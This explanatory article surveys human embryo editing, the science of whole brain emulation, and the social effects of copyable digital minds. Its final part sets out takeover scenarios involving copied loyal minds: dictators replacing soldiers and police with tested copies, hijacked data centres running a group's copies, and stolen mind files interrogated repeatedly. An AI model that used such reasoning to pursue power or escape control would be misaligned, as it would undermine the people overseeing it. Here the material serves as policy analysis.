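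Nobody can yet make ten reliable edits in an embryo. If each edit independently changed both copies in 61% of cells, as in the PCSK9 experiment, all ten would succeed in fewer than 1% of cells. Egli told Zimmer that three, four or perhaps five edits might be possible, but that he expected a limit. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants may be about thirty years away.

The same reasoning suggests that a few edits would do little to enhance height or intelligence. A common height variant adds about a millimetre per copy, so editing ten such variants would add about one centimetre to the height expected from an average genome, and at most two. Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted height out of ten could already be expected to add about three. For intelligence too, editing would achieve more than selection only once scientists could make a great many accurate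 changes at once.

### Companies without many patients

Several American companies formed to pursue embryo editing anyway. One of them, Preventive, says it aims to find out whether the newest tools can safely correct severe genetic conditions before birth. It announced $30 million in funding in 2025, and its investors include Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

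*A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (Mullin, 2025) reported that Manhattan Genomics, a New York company, said it would end genetic disease by fixing harmful mutations in embryos. It closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and obey American law.

Bootstrap Bio is more open about enhancement. The company asks on its website why "only the smart" should have access to smart genes. Its backers include Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates and have said they would use the technology themselves. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company might begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027.

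The medical market for embryo editing is tiny because couples who risk passing on a single-gene disease can usually test their embryos and transfer a healthy one. They need editing mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have sickle cell disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve such couples. India might have 200 couples certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands certain to pass on sickle cell disease, though few of the African couples could afford IVF.

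A business can hardly survive on a dozen patients a year, so investors have a reason to look beyond disease. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, said that heritable modification was "only for enhancement". He thought a well-funded team could produce a pregnancy abroad within one or two years. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology would be ready in three to five years. Three gene-therapy organizations said that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Given the Columbia results, Berry's estimate is believable only for someone willing to ignore safety.

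### Laws that stop at the border

American law blocks such pregnancies indirectly. For about ten years, Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider trials that use edited embryos. Nobody may lawfully begin such a trial without the agency's permission, so the rider works as a ban. However, Congress has to renew it each year, and Manhattan Genomics lobbied to change it. The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory research.

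Most countries with a policy on heritable editing prohibit it. China went further after the He Jiankui case. Scientists there could once hope that a vague regulation would go unenforced, but in 2021 implanting an edited embryo became a specific crime with a maximum sentence of seven years.

The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 1997, is the main binding international rule on editing the genes of future people. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of descendants. It therefore rules out even an edit that would spare a family a fatal disease. About thirty countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, but both ban such editing under their own laws.

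None of these rules stops a company from treating foreign customers in a country that permits it. Patents could do a little more to restrain such a company, because the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use the technology for heritable changes. A company that broke its licence could lose its legitimate business, although a small firm with no other business might not care.

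### A moratorium or a narrow exception

In response to the Columbia preprint, the biologist Paul Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium that would stop heritable use but let laboratory research continue (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler, 2026). In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) called for at least ten years without heritable use, citing the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical and governance questions. The three gene-therapy organizations made a similar proposal in May 2025. They know the science well, but their members also treat patients after birth and would suffer if an embryo-editing scandal turned the public against gene editing.

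Supporters of cautious use start with the families whom testing cannot help. These families could use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt, but some badly want a healthy child who is genetically their own. Treating the child after birth may cost millions of dollars, and KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that treated patients can still pass their mutations on. Egli argues that correcting one cell would be far more efficient than correcting billions later. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, estimates that an embryo edit might cost only a few thousand dollars.

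Amato would eventually extend editing to women who produce few embryos, some of them healthy. This is harder to defend than editing when every embryo is certain to inherit the disease, because it would put healthy embryos at risk. Editing works best before an embryo is old enough to test, so doctors would have to inject the healthy embryos along with the affected ones.

For now, a moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos would sacrifice very little, because even the scientist who has done most to improve the method considers it unsafe. The choice will be harder if early injection eliminates mosaicism. A fixed ten-year ban could then deny a few families a working treatment, while a ban that ended when researchers met agreed safety standards would not. Such standards require research, and the US government does not fund studies on human embryos. Nucleus, which sells predictions of embryos'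 IQ, will support the next stage of Egli's work. A government that wants a narrow medical use may have to pay for the research itself, or companies with wider ambitions will decide what gets studied.

### What could still be undone

With present methods, an edit is permanent for the child because nobody can reverse a change in every cell of a living person. The child also cannot consent to it beforehand.

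One edited child makes almost no difference to the human gene pool. The world's population carries about 16 billion copies of each ordinary gene, and the child adds one or two altered ones. Someone with one altered copy has an even chance of passing it to each of their children. If everyone in the family has two children, the expected number of carriers stays at one per generation. The chance that neither child inherits the edit is one in four, and the chance that it has disappeared by the fifth generation is about 60%. Carriers who wanted to end it sooner could test their embryos and choose ones without the edit.

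A harmful edit would be hard to remove once it was in wide use. If 1% of children born worldwide had edited genes, there would be more than a million such births each year and about 40 million after thirty years. Population averages would hardly change. In an example from Visscher and colleagues, lowering cholesterol by five standard deviations in 1% of people lowers the average by only 0.05 standard deviations. But if an edit turned out to cause dementia at seventy, many of the first carriers would already have grandchildren. Removing it from future generations would mean persuading tens of millions of people to use IVF or have no children, and forcing them would repeat the worst abuses of eugenics.

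Even then, the other 99% of people would still have the original version of the gene. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan go further and argue that methods for reversing edits weaken the case for prohibition. Reversal could help a family that knew exactly what its ancestors had changed. But it would probably require editing another embryo, with the same risk of errors, and every affected family would have to agree.

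The social pressure that embryo selection could create would also make editing hard to stop. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that many parents might edit their children reluctantly. His example was a parent who has suffered racism and feels obliged to change a child's skin colour.

Embryo editing, like other technologies, is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, a problem the technology scholar David Collingridge called the dilemma of control. The medical ethicist Boy Vijlbrief thinks embryo editing may soon reach a point where people know enough to regulate it well and can still do so. Some effects will take seventy years to appear, so governments cannot wait for complete evidence. They could cap the number of edited births while the evidence comes in, since doctors can keep in touch with a few hundred families and offer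 help if something goes wrong.

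## Mind uploading: what it would take to run a brain on a computer

An upload would run on a computer instead of a biological brain. The computer would do the work of neurons, the cells that carry signals through the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which communicate mainly by electrical pulses that affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. Researchers have had a connectome (a map of the neurons and their connections) for a small worm since 1986, but nobody has yet turned it into a faithful working copy of the worm's nervous system.

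### How much detail a copy needs

After a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a plan for the field in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Nobody knew how finely a computer would have to copy a brain, so they estimated the computing power needed for several levels of detail. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reproduces three of these estimates.

| What the computer tracks | Operations per second | Year they expected supercomputers to manage it |
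|---|---|---|
| Pulses passing between neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical reactions within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

The most detailed level needs ten million times as much computing as the simplest. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, three years later than forecast. Most people at the workshop thought tracking the pulses, perhaps with some of the chemistry, would be enough. If they were right, computing power is no longer the main obstacle. But a copy that has to track every cell's chemistry will need a computer millions of times faster than today's scientific supercomputers.

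### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the original, by whatever means, and an emulation as one that gives them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, its answer would probably be made up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

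The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum criteria for a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons (95% on the website, 90% in the report itself), follow an accurate map of their synapses and distinguish different types of cell. It must represent each neuron as at least a single point that fires, and run on the timescale of individual pulses. These criteria are lenient, since they don't require the model to learn, and a model could meet them all and still behave nothing like the animal.

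The largest brain model so far does not meet these requirements. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, and the simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the wiring from medical scans divided into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding roughly two million neurons. After tuning, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with real brain scans across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A network with largely guessed connections can therefore match a coarse measurement of a brain quite well.

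### Mapping, recording and modelling

Mapping starts with a dead brain, which the process destroys. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people proofread its tracings. A newer method swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Researchers can then stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show.

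Recording neurons' activity requires a living brain. Electrodes detect individual pulses, but usually from no more than about a thousand neurons at once. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This works for up to a million neurons in a mouse, but the film is usually too slow to show separate pulses, and light does not penetrate far into the brain. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others respond. This shows which neurons affect which others, while passive recording shows only which ones tend to be active together.

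The model then has to reproduce what the neurons do. In a common simple version, each neuron's voltage V follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

where V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the input from other neurons (expressed as a voltage) and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into sections and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. Modellers use the map to decide which neurons to connect and the recordings to set the numbers in the equations. They may also attach the model to a virtual body, so that its movements change what it senses.

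### From worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Best recording | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten | About half the neurons | 136 detailed neurons that steer a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, with proofreading under way | About 80%, once a second | Separate circuits |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Most of the brain, but not cell by cell | Over 127,000 simplified neurons |
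| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons | 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 neurons with one probe | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Most of these figures come from a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. Nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal at once, and the smallest animal is not the easiest to record. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, so the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. A zebrafish larva has over three hundred times as many neurons, but it is transparent and can live for hours with its head held still in gel.

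The latest fly map, published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, covers a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and the connections between them. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that the project took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. That is about half an hour of proofreading for each of the 166,700 neurons.

### What a human map would cost

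The worm map of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary sheet for the 2025 report, shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. Mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, $86 billion at $1 and $860 million at one cent.

The forecast for 2030 assumes that the price will fall much faster than it has in the past. From 1986 to 2025 it fell by about 12% a year, and at that rate it would reach $1 in about 2060. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to fall by about 60% a year.

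The human totals also assume that a human neuron is as easy to trace as a fly's, but mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, and a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours. At that pace, a mouse brain would take 1.4 million working years. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts proofreading time about eightyfold, which would still leave about 17,500 years. Almost complete automation is therefore essential, and Schons reports that many experts expect it soon.

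Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one human brain in a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Schons estimates that, with automatic proofreading, the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. The cost of later maps matters more for uploading because every person would need their own.

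Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and so to represent nobody in particular. Doctors might test drugs on such an emulation, but it would not be an upload. His optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, though he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will speed up every step, because much of the work is physical handling of tissue. The Allen Institute, where one of the 2025 report's authors works, also said in May 2026 that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. It expected fish and fly emulations within three to eight years.

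### The fruit fly in a virtual body

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released videos of a virtual fly walking, eating and rubbing its legs together. "We've uploaded a fruit fly," its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote in a post that TechYes reproduced. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The virtual body was NeuroMechFly v2, which Futurism attributed to engineers in Lausanne.

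The neuron model came from a 2024 study by Philip Shiu and colleagues. When one neuron fires, it changes the voltage of another by an amount proportional to W × n × s. W is the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain, n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. Shiu's team chose W so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would strongly activate a neuron that extends its mouthparts.

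| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured in one female fly |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions of its chemical messenger |
| Strength of a synapse | One value for all, tuned on the feeding circuit |
| Activity at rest | Assumed to be zero |
| Direct electrical links between neurons, slower chemical signals, learning | Left out |
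| Path from the brain to the muscles | Missing from the map |
| Body | An existing model based on X-ray scans |

In earlier tests, Shiu's team compared 164 of the brain model's predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, with experiments on real flies, and 91% were right. This is good evidence that wiring explains much of how those two circuits work, but we can infer little from it about flight, courtship or memory.

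Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to use it without "damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* In the same article, Andregg conceded that his team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. The team therefore had to design its own link between the brain and legs, and a viewer cannot tell how much of the walking comes from the fly's own circuits.

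The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether the model showed activity seen in real flies, such as the patch of active neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. Eon later explained how it had joined existing brain and body models, but the essay reports that these details only strengthened the objections. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success.

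Shiu's fly model may not meet even the 2025 report's lenient minimum. It includes about 91% of the brain's neurons, enough for the 90% threshold but not for the 95% one. It also represents little diversity of cell types, because it uses the same equation for every neuron and distinguishes only those that excite from those that inhibit. Shiu is an author of the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon.

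The male map of September 2026 supplies the missing nerve cord, though not the muscles. Within days a graduate student used GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a virtual fly in *Minecraft*, and other people had it playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement, and the *Beat Saber* fly had trained on one song and could not play others. A simple way to check any such demonstration would be to scramble the connections and run it again, because if the fly performs just as well, its original wiring was not responsible for the performance.

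### Why wiring is not enough

The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. The effect also depends on the receptors and channels in the membrane, which electron microscopes mostly miss. In one experiment, researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the connectome.

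One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse. The worm has over 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small signalling molecules whose effects last from seconds to hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included them. In people, similar chemicals affect bonding and other behaviour, so an upload without them might have the wrong moods even if its memories were right.

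A brain also changes its connections as it learns. The connections in Shiu's model are fixed, so the virtual fly cannot form lasting memories. A human upload built this way might recall its old life but could not form a lasting memory of anything after the scan.

More recordings would help to fill these gaps, but a great many would be needed. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If their scaling trend continued, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will remain physically impossible. They hope instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to a preserved human brain. Schons calls this approach speculative, and it would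 have to work for types of neuron that worms and flies do not have.

### Testing a copy

A good test compares the model with data its builders didn't use. Researchers can check whether it predicts new recordings, whether its virtual body behaves like the animal's in unfamiliar surroundings, and whether switching off a neuron has the same effect in the model as in the animal. The last check is especially useful because very different model settings can produce the same normal activity but may give different results once a neuron is switched off.

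For an upload, the test must also show that the emulation matches one particular individual. Even worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Someone emulating a typical worm could perhaps ignore these differences, but in a human brain some of them would hold a particular person's memories. Researchers could test for this by teaching a mouse a maze, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation could find its way through. A mouse that had never seen the maze would serve as a comparison.

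Tests of a human upload would be weaker because examiners would have to depend on behaviour. Few recordings of the original's neurons would exist, and the scan would have destroyed the brain. Relatives could ask about private memories that the person had never written down. Correct answers would be strong evidence that those memories had survived, but a subtle change in judgement or affection might take years to notice.

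### Consciousness and survival

Even if an upload passed every test, philosophers would still disagree about whether it felt anything. Whatever led the original brain to insist that it was conscious would lead an accurate copy to do the same, so the copy's insistence would not persuade a sceptic.

Functionalists believe that a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. David Chalmers defends a version of this view by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking and acting as before, so any loss of consciousness would have to happen without the person noticing. John Searle argued that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain, and that a computer model of a mind doesn't think, just as a model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which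 ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, also doubt that an upload on an ordinary computer would be conscious, because the structure of its chips is very different from that of a brain.

A conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. If a person consists of memories and character that continue over time, a good upload is the same person. But if a person is a living organism, the original dies in the scanner and a new person wakes up with their memories. Copying is a problem for the first view, because two uploads from one scan would soon lead separate lives and could not both be identical to the original. Derek Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, and that having a successor with one's memories and character is about as good as ordinary survival.

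These disagreements matter a great deal to a healthy person, who would give up the rest of their life to be scanned. Suppose someone expects 40 more good years and sees a 20% chance that the upload would be conscious and would preserve what matters in survival. The upload would have to offer more than 200 equally good years to be worth the risk on average. At the same odds, a patient with one month left would need only a little over five good months. Someone who waited until death to have their brain preserved would lose no years of life, but nobody yet knows which details the preservation must save. The calculation also assumes that the upload's life would be good, which would depend partly on who controlled the file.

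## What happens when minds can be copied

Suppose that uploading works, and that an upload is conscious and can do the job of the person it was copied from. Anyone with its file and enough computers could run, pause, copy or erase it.

### A longer and faster life

Besides outliving its body, an upload could keep backups. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects uploads to be able to afford a new backup every five minutes, as they experience time. If a fire destroyed the computer, the upload would then lose a few minutes of memory. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) adds that digital minds need not suffer disease, ageing or bad weather, and that a comfortable life might cost them much less than it costs a human.

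A faster computer would also let an upload think faster. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year would take less than nine hours, and a ten-minute phone call from a human friend would seem to last a week. An uploaded scientist could do forty years of reading and calculation in about 15 days, but a laboratory experiment that took one day would seem to her to last nearly three years.

Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, and the first uploads would be expensive even at modest speeds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are powerful AI chips. Each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at no more than about five times human speed. Even at that speed, a subjective year would cost $35 million to $140 million. Storing a paused copy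 would be far cheaper, so many early customers might exist mainly as backups until prices fall.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson calls uploads "ems" and assumes they are cheap to run. In an interview with Gizmodo, he gave the example of training one upload as a good lawyer and then making a billion copies. If the hardware for each copy costs $1 an hour and clients pay $100, every extra copy brings in $99 an hour. Firms would keep making copies until competition pushed the price down to little more than $1, which is too little for a human lawyer to live on.

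Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and programmers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. He expects most workers to be copies of about 1,000 people. If one lawyer does 10% more work than another on the same hardware, employers have little reason to run the second. Many copies would start in the morning, do one task and end or retire by evening.

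In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson explains why such an economy would grow so fast. Today, factories can make machines faster than families can raise workers, and extra machines are of little use without workers to run them. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling the machines alone raises output by 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. If factories could also make the hardware that emulated workers run on, the economy could double in about the time factories take to reproduce themselves, which Hanson puts at a few weeks.

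He also argues from history. By his figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 and then by about 67. Another fall of similar size would bring it to between 3 and 12 weeks. This is weak evidence because it rests on only two transitions. The argument about factories is better, though it holds only if mines and power stations expand just as quickly.

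### Where the forecast is weakest

Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and minds too complicated to redesign. He also assumes that when uploads arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability. That assumption already looks wrong in 2026, when AI does a lot of skilled work and human uploads are still decades away. If superintelligence produces the first uploads, employers will probably have cheaper workers, and the labour market Hanson describes may never form. But his point about copying would still apply to any mind that exists as software.

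Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence needed for his extraordinary claim that the economy would double monthly. He also asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, who would serve them without complaint. Hanson does describe uploads as agreeable workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours a day, but he also expects them to be as exceptional as Olympic champions.

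Hanson defended low wages by pointing out that nearly all human beings lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, which Caplan found more frightening than comforting. Hanson's better answer is that a poor upload need not feel hunger, pain or exhaustion. It could also retire cheaply by running slowly. But at a thousandth of human speed, a calendar year would pass in less than nine subjective hours, so the retiree would have little chance to respond if society turned against it.

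Hanson says people would lose their wages but live comfortably on investments in the new economy. He advises them to hold assets that don't depend on wages. People with nothing to invest can't follow that advice, so most of the world would depend on governments or charity to share the gains.

### One loyal mind, copied a million times

Most people would resist being deleted at the end of a day's work. But a few might accept it, for a cause or because they saw the survival of a close copy as their own, and an employer or ruler could choose to copy those few. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) calls a group of related uploads who are each ready to die for the group's aims a "superorganism".

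A ruler could create such a group by saving one mind when it was rested and loyal. Examiners would test copies in staged situations and inspect their software. The ruler would run each copy for a short time and, before experience could change its loyalties, replace it with a fresh one from the same file. Shulman thinks the copies could be several times more productive because they would always work at peak condition. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, uploads who insisted on staying alive could not compete with them.

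The political consequences could be worse. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them may refuse an order, leak a document or join a coup. Copies of one carefully tested loyalist would be much less likely to do so, and the dictator could assign one to watch each of the other residents. Deterrence would also weaken. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its rival by striking first but will lose 90% of its inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would dread that war, but a superorganism of copied minds could treat the losses as routine deletions and replace its members afterwards.

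Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping copies' values identical is wasteful. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and resetting them all to one file erases that knowledge. He argued that property and contracts could provide most of the same gains. For example, an upload could agree before copying that each copy would run only as long as it could pay. He concluded that organizations of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's, but would not span the world.

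This answer works well for a whole economy, where specialized knowledge is valuable, but it is less reassuring about a coup, because guards need little new knowledge and the plotters may need them to stay loyal for only a few weeks.

Soldiers copied from one mind would share the same weaknesses. An enemy who stole the mind's file could try a million tricks on one copy and use the best on the whole army. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes this kind of attack and recommends that several parts of society jointly control any autonomous army or police force. Threats of personal punishment would not deter members of a superorganism, so the paper suggests penalties aimed at the group's goals or at whoever created the group.

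Shulman also saw a peaceful use for loyal copies. Two hostile countries could form a joint inspection team from copies that each side trusted. The team would search both countries, report any breach of a treaty and then return to the state saved before the inspection, so neither side would learn the other's legitimate secrets.

### The danger of the transition

If two countries had economies of equal size and one economy began doubling every month, it would be 64 times as large as the other after six months. As with molecular factories, the slower country would have a strong reason to attack early or steal the technology.

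Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, less confidently, that it might also help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. Scans of more people would then be ready to run when the models worked, which would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

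Computers have become much faster since then, so a slow start is less likely than it was. But if each early upload needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips, ten million chips could run only 250 to 1,000 uploads. The first months might still be slow, unless AI had already made computing far cheaper.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the safety of emulation would depend largely on computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time, but if thieves can easily take it, a small group with one emulation file could fill other people's data centres with copies. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, so owners' control is far from complete. Bostrom and Shulman add that hacking would make conquest more profitable. Killing a human population destroys a country's production, but an attacker who deleted a digital population could run their own workers on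 the same hardware.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and free software, assuming that defenders could keep computers secure. If defenders could not do so, openness might make emulation more dangerous. The argument for openness applies only to the tools. A scan of a particular person should stay private, because publishing it would let anyone run that person.

### In the owner's hands

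*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that digital people would by default have no legal rights. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares uploads with very small children, who also depend on others for survival. Unlike a child, an upload would have an adult's understanding and might never become independent. Chomanski quotes Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an upload, or copy it without detection.

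A thief who stole a copy of someone's mind could interrogate it for passwords, note which threats worked and start again with a fresh copy that remembered nothing. The original might never find out. Bostrom and Shulman therefore compare this kind of software piracy to kidnapping.

Running minds at high speed would make abuse worse. At 1,000 times human speed, a captive mind would experience a 48-hour weekend as five and a half years. A thousand captives would endure a total of about 5,500 years in that weekend, perhaps inside a computer that nobody else ever inspected.

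Hanson argues that enslaving uploads would bring little profit when wages were close to the cost of hardware. But by his own figures, an upload could earn four times its hardware cost, which would give its owner three quarters of its earnings. Some owners would also want obedience or revenge rather than money. Even requiring consent would protect uploads poorly. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could agree to endless copying, and the copies could become an enormous exploited underclass.

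*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and sue, and suggests considering a ban on simulating a living person without consent. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Sandberg proposed that uploads should own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection for it.

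Chomanski doubts that any single authority would reliably enforce such rules. He would prefer uploads to be free to move between countries and to use their earnings to hire competing protection agencies. This could work well for an upload with a salary and an open internet connection, but captives and the brain-damaged uploads that flawed early scans might produce would have neither. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that we would have a duty to look after these damaged uploads. Governments would have to protect uploads who could not pay.

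### Inheritance, guilt and death

Suppose a widow has her brain scanned, and the scan destroys it. If the law treats this as death, her children inherit her house and her upload owns nothing. If the law treats the upload as the widow, the children may never inherit. If the scanning company starts two uploads, both will remember buying the house and may claim it. She could prevent most of these disputes by putting her property in a trust before the scan and naming the copy that would control it. Lawmakers would still have to decide what to do about owners who never die.

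A copy's guilt depends on when it was made. Suppose an upload makes a copy on Monday, commits a murder on Tuesday and makes another copy on Wednesday. Monday's copy has killed nobody, though it may be guilty of conspiracy if the murder was already planned. Wednesday's copy remembers the murder. Bostrom and Shulman note that we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and they think related copies might share responsibility in a similar way. If the law excused Wednesday's copy, a murderer could escape punishment by living on as the copy while the original served the sentence.

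Uploads could make themselves harder for courts to reach by keeping copies abroad. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a legal analysis of algorithms that control legal entities, which could do the same. If such an algorithm had copies in three jurisdictions, a court that seized the assets of one copy would not affect the others.

Prison sentences would have to account for how fast an uploaded prisoner's mind runs. A prisoner running at 1,000 times human speed would live through ten years in under four days, while ten calendar years would feel like less than four days to one running at a thousandth of human speed.

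People disagree most about deletion. Hanson expects uploads to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, reports that some supporters of emulation instead believe each copy immediately becomes a separate person and that ending it is death.

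The law could avoid choosing between these views by considering consent and how much experience would be lost. Deleting an hour-old copy that had agreed to it might be lawful, while deleting one that had lived separately for ten years, with no recent backup, would be killing. The copy would need to be able to withdraw its consent during that hour, or the original could agree to another person's death. Pausing an upload would also need a time limit, because an upload that is never restarted is little better off than a deleted one.

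### Who gets a vote

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked for ideas about democracy among uploads in the LessWrong post *Ideas wanted*. The simplest rule, giving each instance one vote, would fail quickly. If an upload and all its copies each made one new copy every hour, they would outnumber 100 million voters in 27 hours. The only limit would be hardware, so a candidate who could rent enough computers could create a majority for election day and delete it afterwards.

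One suggested reply is to make new copies wait before they can vote, as children do. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would complete a wait of 18 subjective years in under a week, while a wait of 18 calendar years would leave it without a vote for 18,000 subjective years.

Another proposal was to divide a person's vote among all their copies, so that copying would bring no political advantage. But a thief who made a million copies of someone could reduce the victim's share to almost nothing, unless the law gave illegal copies no vote. Lawful copies would have to share one vote even after living apart for decades. If Hanson were right that uploads would be copied from 1,000 originals, they would also have good reason to rebel, because billions of them would do nearly all the work with 1,000 votes between them, while each human being had a whole vote.

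Hanson thinks it is feasible to weight votes by how fast an upload runs, though this would need intrusive monitoring. The argument for weighting is that a fast upload experiences more time during a government's term than a slow one. But running faster costs money, so the rich could buy influence.

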